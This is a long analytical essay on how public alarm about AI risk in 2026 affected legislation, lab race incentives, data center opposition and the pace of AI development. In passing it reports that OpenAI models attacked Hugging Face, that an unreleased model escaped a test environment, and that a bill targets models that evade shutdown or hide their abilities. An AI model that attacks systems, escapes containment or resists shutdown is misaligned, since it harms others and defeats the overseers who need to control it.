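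Other countries mostly issued declarations. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising outside testing "where appropriate" but setting no deadlines. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. These all came after Coxon's post, but governments plan summits months ahead, so the timing alone doesn't show that alarm put AI on the agenda.

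| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Under way before September 8? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Yes |
| EU enforcement against general-purpose models | Binding since August 2 | Yes, under a law of 2024 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Partly; a voluntary security framework existed in August |
| Order on the name "Super Intelligence" | Binding on federal agencies | Unclear |
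| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Yes, since July |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, in a revised version | Yes, in its original version |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed; SAFE only as a draft for discussion | No published text |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | On hold when last reported | Probably |
| Amodei's proposals | Proposed by a company's chief executive | The general idea, yes |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Unclear |

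The two California laws are the newest binding safety rules in the table. Alarm over Coxon can't have produced them, because the legislature's session ended on August 31 and Newsom had signed both by about September 10. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The Hugging Face attack may have helped both laws pass.

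It is too early to call the 2026 wave a failure. December 6 was 89 days after Coxon's post, and 89 days after the extinction statement, the 2023 wave had also produced only voluntary commitments from companies. Biden's order came on day 153, which the 2026 wave will reach on February 8, 2027. Democrats will control Congress by then, and LaCasse notes that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, though Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

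### What changed Ted Lieu's mind

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, wrote in the *New York Times* in January 2023 that AI freaked him out, and he called for regulation. The pause letter came out two months later, so it didn't cause his alarm.

By 2024 he was helping to lead the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress should crack down on advanced models. He told *Politico* that being scared of them wasn't enough reason to write a law, and that he would need to know what harm it was supposed to stop. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, thought it would be wrong to require licenses for frontier AI and said his colleagues had become more realistic about killer robots. IBM, Meta and other companies had spent months lobbying against strict rules. Lawmakers may have changed their views because of the lobbying, because nothing terrible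 had happened, or both.

On July 23, 2026, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for violations. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally only models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. The department could issue an order if a model tried to evade a shutdown or hide its abilities, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Lieu cited OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

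This apparent reversal is consistent with Lieu's request in 2024 for a specific harm, since he now had one. The attack may not have caused the bill, though. Legislation this detailed usually takes longer than two days to write, and Moran had introduced a related bill on reporting AI incidents a month earlier. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) mentions another bill, from Senator Mark Warner, that came out on the day of OpenAI's disclosure. The attack probably drew attention to these bills rather than prompting them, much as Kingdon would expect.

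Coxon's thread changed Lieu's position even less. Lieu responded by renewing his call for a kill switch. Obernolte had also changed his position by the summer, when he and the Democrat Lori Trahan were leading the original FRONTIER Act. For both men, the main change came before the September alarm. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that an incident can persuade lawmakers whom general fear has not.

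### The case for waiting until people calm down

Opponents of regulation often call alarm about AI a technopanic, a moral panic about a new technology. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, May 2023) describes a four-stage cycle. First, hardly anybody knows the technology, and a few critics invent or exaggerate its dangers. Next, politicians and journalists repeat the fears, which get wilder as outlets compete. Then people start using the technology, and the fears fade. Finally, the critics move on to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and wanted lawmakers to hold off on new rules aimed at it until the hysteria passed.

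Victorian newspapers blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides, and in 1927 a German physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records, fearing that recordings would destroy live music. If legislators had shared these fears, they might have banned useful things for no good reason.

But Grady and Castro themselves point out that policymakers did little to restrict these earlier technologies, so their history can't show that laws written during a panic turn out badly, only that some fears were silly. They also chose only creative media. If they had included asbestos or leaded gasoline, where the warnings were right, waiting for people to calm down would look much worse.

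Their forecast that familiarity would reduce fear hasn't held up well for AI either. Concern in Pew's surveys was as high in June 2026 as in 2023, although chatbots had become ordinary. A legislature that had followed their advice to wait would still be waiting. The advice also lacks a rule for when to stop waiting if people stay worried because the danger is real.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue more carefully in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics are levelheaded, but argue that extreme rhetoric can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that stop useful innovation. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Such an idea can make a licensing system look moderate, even though licensing could do a lot of damage if the danger is small.

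The first wave only partly supports this. Alarm led people to propose strict rules, including SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed that bill and California passed a transparency law instead. American governments didn't adopt anything close to the extreme proposals. That may be partly because people like Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley argued against them, so the outcome doesn't show that their worry was baseless. The strict proposals in the second wave are more serious, and a future law based on the MONITOR Act would be a much better test.

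#### Rules that backfire

A safety rule can cause deaths if people respond to it by doing something more dangerous. The law scholar Kevin Frazier gives an example in The Fulcrum's *Beware of Panic Policies*. In November 2001, when Americans were frightened of flying, the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed that babies under two, who could fly free on a parent's lap, have their own seats. Some parents would have driven instead of buying another ticket, and driving is far more dangerous. Other pediatricians calculated that even if nobody had switched to driving and a seat had cost only $20 a round trip, the rule would have cost about $4.3 million for each year of life it saved. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected the proposal.

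Frazier sees a similar danger in banning chatbots for young people's mental health, since there are too few psychiatrists to replace them. This is a good reason to ask what people would do without a chatbot before banning it. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the alternative to a dangerous release may just be a later one. The baby-seat story also ended well because an agency with its own experts could reject a popular idea. It could equally support creating an AI regulator before the next scare, so that someone competent can do the calculation.

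#### When AI becomes ordinary politics

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht worries less about fear than about what politicians do with a popular issue. Once voters care about AI, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning for. Sanders fits it into his fight against corporations, and Hawley into his fight against big technology companies. Whether an AI bill passes then depends on how voters feel about prices, jobs or socialism, and very little on whether it would make AI safer. Public attention brings political power but also makes the outcome less predictable.

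An AI law that is only roughly right could be worse than none. Leicht thinks, for example, that heavy-handed rules for frontier models could lead companies to use their best systems internally instead of releasing them, which would leave the public with less control. He would rather have experts from industry and the safety movement settle the details quietly, before voters take much interest. He concedes that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives should get a chance to work out a solution that voters can then judge.

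Leicht thinks public attention is sometimes needed, both to achieve large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs and to block a policy. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Musicians in Nashville, child-safety groups and people afraid of extinction had all opposed the moratorium, and they didn't need to agree on what should replace it.

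The events of autumn 2026 fit his account in some ways. Trump's order changed AI's name, which was theater rather than technically precise policy. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer formally has its Republican co-lead, though Trahan was still talking to Obernolte. But three months of intense attention didn't stop people from writing careful legislation. The bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune was the kind of bipartisan compromise Leicht recommends, and the reported obstacle to it was a disagreement with a company. The December bills are also more detailed than the September proposals, and SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

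The calm period is also a problem for his alternative. AI was much less prominent in 2024 than in 2023 or 2026, but Congress didn't pass a quiet compromise on frontier safety. Leicht would answer that companies that refuse to compromise leave advocates with little choice but to appeal to the public, a risk he warns the industry about.

### The case for using the window

The opposite view is that there are plenty of good ideas but not enough attention. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, from the summer of 2026, argues that governments and companies already know many useful safety measures but don't apply them. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to build a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended it for years, and the Trump administration's AI plan mentions it, but the law still doesn't require it.

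According to the article, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with human-level general abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. That is only 7% of Congress, and by the article's count about three members push for safety even when it somewhat hurts their own interests. The article's doubling time of 5.5 months can't describe the whole period, because growth from four members to 40 in three and a half years is about one doubling a year. In Europe, senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. If companies can reach officials every week, campaigners may get a hearing only when the public is alarmed.

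The author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and admits that readers should discount the argument for that reason. The counts are still useful, because a shortage of interested politicians would explain why sensible measures go unused. But they don't prove that lack of interest is the only obstacle. By the end of September many politicians were interested, yet turf fights, a hostile president and disagreements over the text still stopped a bill.

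Alarm may be necessary for a federal law on frontier models, but it hasn't been sufficient. Congress passed no such law in 2023, even though AI dominated the hearings. Supporters of the view that alarm is necessary can point to calm years such as 2025, when Congress passed a law against intimate deepfakes but nothing on frontier models.

California's record counts against the claim that bills pass only during a scare. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 sixteen months after the extinction statement, then signed SB 53 a year later, when there was no comparable alarm. The best explanation seems to be that the scare of 2023 led people to write an ambitious bill and legislators to learn the subject, and a calmer period let them settle on a version the governor would sign. Grady and Castro could take this as proof that waiting improves a law, though their opponents could reply that without the scare there would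 have been no bill to improve.

CAISI had a similar history. The government created it after the 2023 alarm, it survived the reversal of 2025, and it now has staff who can test models, so the SAFE AI Act's sponsors could give it new powers instead of creating a new body. This kind of effect is easy to miss in a count of laws passed within a few months, and for the 2026 wave it may not be visible until 2028 or later.

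*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* mainly recommends repeated conversations with the 100 to 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists who shape policy, rather than frightening the public, on the theory that one meeting convinces hardly anyone. Leicht also wants proposals in politicians' hands before voters demand action, so the two positions are closer than they look. They still differ on what to do when the private meetings fail, and on whether a law that passes because voters are frightened is likely to be better than no law.

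## Does alarm slow AI development or speed it up?

Without a federal law, alarm has affected the pace of AI mainly through the towns where companies want to build data centers and through founders, investors and lab executives, some of whom responded to the danger by building AI faster.

### Fear as a reason to build

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI to build advanced AI. Altman had explained his reasoning to Musk in a May 2015 email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against the company. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first.

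Google owned DeepMind, and fear had played a part in that lab's origins too. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* traces the lab's origins to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the promise and perils of human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped found the conference in 2006. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, invested in DeepMind a year later. In 2021 he led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started.

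In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down the whole field, but DeepMind's early history fits Altman's account.

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Amodei writes that they hoped to make AI less dangerous than it would be if their company didn't exist, by showing rivals that responsible practices were possible. He also admits that this works best when the company is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the most careful lab isn't careful enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety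 doesn't justify the faster race.

Salon goes further and says it is plausible that there would be no race today without the people who feared it. This seems too strong. Google had plenty of money and talent, its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and chips kept getting cheaper. But Google kept its best language models to itself, partly out of caution, until the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT pushed it to rush out a rival. Without OpenAI, the public race might have started a year or two later, though this is a guess because nobody knows how long Google's caution would have lasted.

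The effect of founding Anthropic is even less clear. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built much the same models there if they had not feared the risks of AI. A third strong lab put pressure on the other two, but creating it split up a talented team. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint may have changed which company started the race more than when it started.

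All of this came from the fears of a small group, years before most people had heard of AI risk. It shows what worried people with money and technical skill can do, but it isn't evidence that public alarm speeds up AI development.

### Money, talent and the fear of a rival

Some critics of the labs say that warnings advertise AI's power. If so, warnings should attract investors. Anthropic went public ten weeks after Jacob Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. The shares sold for $83, opened about 17% higher and closed their first day at a price that valued the company at over $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀*.

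So the alarm didn't scare investors off, but it's much harder to say that it attracted them, because the quality of Anthropic's models was reason enough to buy. Now that the shares trade daily, researchers could check whether they rise relative to other AI stocks when Anthropic's staff issue a warning.

The evidence that fear attracts talent is better. Salon cites a *New York Times* article that reports that the effective altruism movement talked so much about the danger that many young people went to work on it, and that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement. Some would have joined the industry anyway for the pay or the intellectual interest. Many went into safety research, which can also speed up development. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Amodei and other safety researchers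 there also helped show that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend billions on both.

Alarm can speed up AI development if people fear that a rival will get ahead. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warns that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside lab leaders who were asking for restraint.

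The atomic bomb is the usual precedent for alarm speeding up development. American scientists urged their government to work on it because they feared that Germany would build one. Germany never came close, and the Americans kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered.

The United States and China would compete over AI even if neither feared the technology itself, because it is valuable to armies and businesses. Alarm about extinction probably adds only a little to this competition. It could even help the two countries cooperate, since neither would gain from an AI that nobody controls. The fear that speeds up development is mainly each country's fear of what the other would do with a powerful AI under its control.

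### The pause that no lab took

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No leading lab announced a pause. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups, and in May it said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company. Elon Musk had signed the letter, but by July he had announced his own new AI company, xAI.

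Altman said in April, while criticizing the letter, that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier and may simply not have been ready to train a successor. So the letter probably had almost no direct effect on the pace of AI, even if it helped get politicians interested.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could barely deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company, Anthropic. A freeze in 2023 would have left it well behind OpenAI, while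 a slowdown in 2026 would come when it is among the leaders.

### Why labs ask for a slowdown and keep going

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, signed by 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It asks the American government to support work on the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a later count of 1,224 and points out that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

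On September 12, four days after Coxon's thread, the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk agreed an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

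A simple game shows why they might all mean it and still not slow down. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one of them races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each lab that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each lab 100. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

payoff = share of the market − chance of disaster × cost of disaster

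If both race, for instance, each can expect 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| Lab A races | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. Each lab's payoff is 20 higher if it races, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI labs.

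Alarm can change the outcome by convincing the labs that a disaster would cost them more. Racing gains a lab 30 of the market and raises the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, so it stops being worthwhile once a disaster costs more than 30/0.1 = 300. If alarm raises the cost from 100 to only 250, both labs still race, but each now expects a payoff of 50 − 0.2 × 250 = 0. This could explain why executives plead for a slowdown in the same month that they release new models. At the original cost of 100, a fine or a loss of customers worth more than 20 would also be enough to make each lab slow down.

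People who think AI could kill everyone must put the harm from a disaster far above 300, yet some of them run AI labs. This fits the model if they believe their own lab adds very little to the danger because others would build the same thing anyway. If racing adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk, the threshold rises from 300 to 30,000. A founder who believes their lab is safer than its rivals may even think racing reduces the danger, and then no amount of fear will make them stop. This was roughly the reasoning behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

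The labs have more room to cooperate than this suggests, because they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to go slowly for as long as the other does. A lab that cheats gains 20 once and loses 20 in every later round, so cheating lowers its expected total if the chance of another round is always above 50%. Self-improving AI weakens the incentive to cooperate, since a lab may suspect that whoever wins the next round wins for good. The labs must also be able to catch cheaters, which is why Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company.

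A deal between American labs would also leave out China. Amodei says the labs can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese companies without losing it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If he's right, the democracies can't slow down for longer than that on their own and stay ahead. Investors are another obstacle. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the story of AI's growth, so a serious slowdown could hurt many people who have never used a chatbot.

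### Opposition to data centers

People who live near proposed data centers don't face this dilemma, because they lose nothing if a rival company builds its models first. Their opposition has also stopped or delayed more than the open letters have. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% of respondents said it wasn't good to build data centers rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area. Over the summer of 2026, two governors who had welcomed the industry, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction.

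Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the firm's total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

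The $130 billion is a large sum, but it is about 4% of the future spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to by late October. Bloomberg put that total at more than $3 trillion.

The two totals aren't strictly comparable. The first covers projects by any developer in the United States in a single quarter, while the second covers five companies' commitments, including leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Delayed projects may also go ahead later, and developers can move blocked ones to another county. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion worth over two years. If the same split held in early 2026, they blocked only about $37 billion of the $130 billion.

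The industry wouldn't slow much if it lost 4% of its computing power. If the total doubled every six months (an illustrative rate), the industry would make up that loss in about 11 days. Losing half would set it back six months. Opposition would therefore have to grow several times over before it noticeably affected frontier AI, which is possible at its recent rate of growth. Data centers also take years to build, so projects blocked in early 2026 could hardly have affected that year's models.

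Most opponents of data centers object to their local effects rather than trying to slow AI down. Data Center Watch lists electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space as their common complaints. One resident told local media that consumers, not developers, end up paying for grid improvements. A company could satisfy many of these people by paying for its own power and building somewhere quieter, and then train the same model. Fear of extinction had even less to do with why projects were stopped between January and March, since Coxon's warning came months later.

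### What slowed down, and what didn't

Two American labs had already slowed down in some respects before Coxon resigned. The government's summer restrictions suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Officials' worries and an actual incident are enough to explain these delays.

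OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September despite the pause in training. In the week of Coxon's warning, Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at about the same time, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. At least some customers were clearly not put off by the alarm.

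A week after the four leaders spoke up, 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026) called the slowdown empty talk, because new models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already seemed to be in testing. By the end of November, all three companies and Meta had released stronger models. But these releases are weak evidence of insincerity, because the companies had probably done much of the training before September. A real slowdown would show up first in decisions about the next generation of models.

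Anthropic made such a decision when it delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for a law.

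It isn't clear how much public alarm contributed to these steps. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the training to meet a higher standard of safety, not because of an incident. In his September essay, he says he changed his mind about slowing down because of how fast AI was starting to improve itself and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He does not list public opinion as a reason. But the essay appeared four days after an Anthropic employee's resignation alarmed much of the country, and the company had to convince its staff and lawmakers that it was serious. Dated internal documents could show whether Anthropic was planning the delay before September 8.

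Spending shows no sign of a slowdown. According to *Fortune*'s October figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The companies had signed many of the contracts before September, so their plans for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of whether alarm slows spending. Even OpenAI's November 30 appeal for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

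Public alarm has therefore probably slowed AI a little, by weeks rather than months. Even Anthropic's six weeks may overstate the effect on the frontier. If the leading lab is four weeks ahead and waits for six, the next lab overtakes it and the frontier is delayed by only four weeks.

The founders' earlier, private fear probably sped up AI development more than public alarm has slowed it. If that fear brought the race forward by even one year, offsetting it would take almost nine six-week delays, each slowing the whole industry. The next useful evidence will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Google either delay their own next models or use Anthropic's delay to get ahead.

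## Is overreaction or underreaction the greater danger?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a respectable subject, fears that public alarm could one day permanently stop AI development. He explained why in an interview with UnHerd in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit.

### From too little concern to too much

Bostrom thinks it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI, because he believes any really great future requires machine superintelligence. But he also thinks society spent decades ignoring the dangers of developing it. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023) reproduces a transcript in which Bostrom says that roughly 10,000 people were building AI while about five were thinking about how to control it. He therefore welcomed the new attention to the risks and thought there should be slightly more of it.

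He worried about how fast attitudes had changed. If the public and politicians kept moving in the same direction at the same speed for several more years, they would end up with something close to a permanent ban. He doubted they would stop at the right point, because people move in herds, and he compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely. AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it. Existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship might then help lock in that orthodoxy, a result he called a "permafrost".

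Bostrom argues that even a permanent halt to AI wouldn't be safe, because humanity would still face other dangerous inventions, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, without a superintelligence to help. As an invented example, suppose each of the three technologies has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI comes last, humanity survives all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If AI comes first and then removes the other two dangers, the probability is 90%. Building AI first would remain the better choice unless rushing raised the risk from AI above 27%. Bostrom adds that people need some time to prepare for AI, so timing matters as well as order.

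The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* misleadingly presented these remarks as a retreat. Bostrom called an overshoot unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier. He did say he regretted having focused on the risks, but mostly because so many others had now taken up the subject.

The trend Bostrom was extrapolating stopped soon afterward. Concern in Pew's surveys leveled off, and within 15 months Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order. This suggests that self-reinforcing alarm can fade long before it leads to a ban, though it doesn't refute Bostrom, who never said the overshoot was likely.

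### Replies from people who wanted more alarm

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is about as worried about AI as any organization, agreed with some of this. He says the institute's leaders think that never building AI with human-level general abilities would be the worst catastrophe in history and would destroy nearly all of the future's value. But he considers underreaction far more likely than overreaction, and far more harmful. He expects some overreaction in any realistic future in which humanity survives, because governments rarely get anything exactly right. He thinks building superintelligence a few decades too late would be bad, but much less bad than never building it or rushing to build it and dying.

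Mowshowitz puts the chance that humanity never builds such AI at between 1% and 10%, assuming building it isn't too difficult technically and civilization holds together for a few decades. He doubts a taboo would last. If he had to choose between never building it and going ahead, he would accept some risk of extinction, more than 2% but far less than 50%.

One reader of Bostrom's essay pointed out that a society has a thousand years to reverse excessive caution but can't reverse extinction. Bostrom had already answered that civilization is unlikely to stay on track for that long. But another reader noted that people can reduce the other dangers without superintelligence, for example by settling other planets, so only the extra safety from AI should count in its favor. In the calculation above, if other measures cut the risks from biology and nanotechnology to 5% each, putting AI last gives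 an 81% chance of survival, and putting AI first is better only if its own risk is below about 19%.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, expects people to take dramatic steps that don't help much while failing to take simple ones that would. He objected to the idea that society's response must be either too strong or too weak overall. The autumn of 2026 seemed to fit his expectation, as a presidential order changed the government's name for AI while the law still didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

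### The same dispute in 2026

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to think worrying about rogue AI was a waste of talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) explains that he changed his mind by comparing track records. An engineer who checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent AI skeptic, found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman reports that events are running five months ahead of that scenario.

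The predictions that came true were about what AI would be able to do, so they are good evidence about how fast AI improves but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. Zitron is also easier to rebut than someone who expects AI to become extremely capable but doubts that it will exterminate people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and disagrees with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Messer (2026) is more dismissive in *The death of humanity*, predicting "the most magical age in human history" instead of extinction.

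In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity came instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Covid-19 had killed 7 million when Lewis wrote, about three years into the pandemic. He thinks fears of this kind produce rules that stifle economies and hurt the poor most.

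The pandemic is a strange example. The 7 million are only the deaths that governments recorded, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit was closer to the truth than somebody who had said in 2019 that pandemics were nothing to worry about. Some of the famine forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them by breeding better wheat and rice.

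Neither side asks for quite what its titles suggest. *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (Foster, 2026) says Bregman wants people to call their representatives, protest, donate to safety groups and talk to each other, which Foster finds ludicrously mild if the world is about to end. None of these actions is panic, if panic means alarm that drives out deliberation. Bregman can also imagine the public reaction going too far. *Tempering the power of the machine* (Otago Daily Times), which draws on his BBC lectures, recalls that American temperance campaigners got alcohol banned by constitutional amendment, and advises anyone who wants to avoid provoking an equally drastic response to learn from the past.

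### Nuclear power

Fear of nuclear power is the best-documented case of alarm that did harm, though not in the United States, the country people usually mention. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly while interest rates and building costs rose. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. The American regulator approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, a gap that began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for it.

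The freeze began for economic reasons, though alarm probably lengthened it. The accident made things worse because regulators demanded expensive changes to plants still under construction. Even so, utilities finished about 50 of those plants, and the nuclear share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990.

Germany is a clearer case. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the government immediately shut almost half of the country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Their working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), found that air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, and that the phase-out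 cost roughly $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* attributes $8.7 billion of that to the pollution.

The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The first estimate was about €11 billion at the exchange rate of early 2020, so anyone who still quotes it is using a figure that the economists have since cut by at least a quarter.

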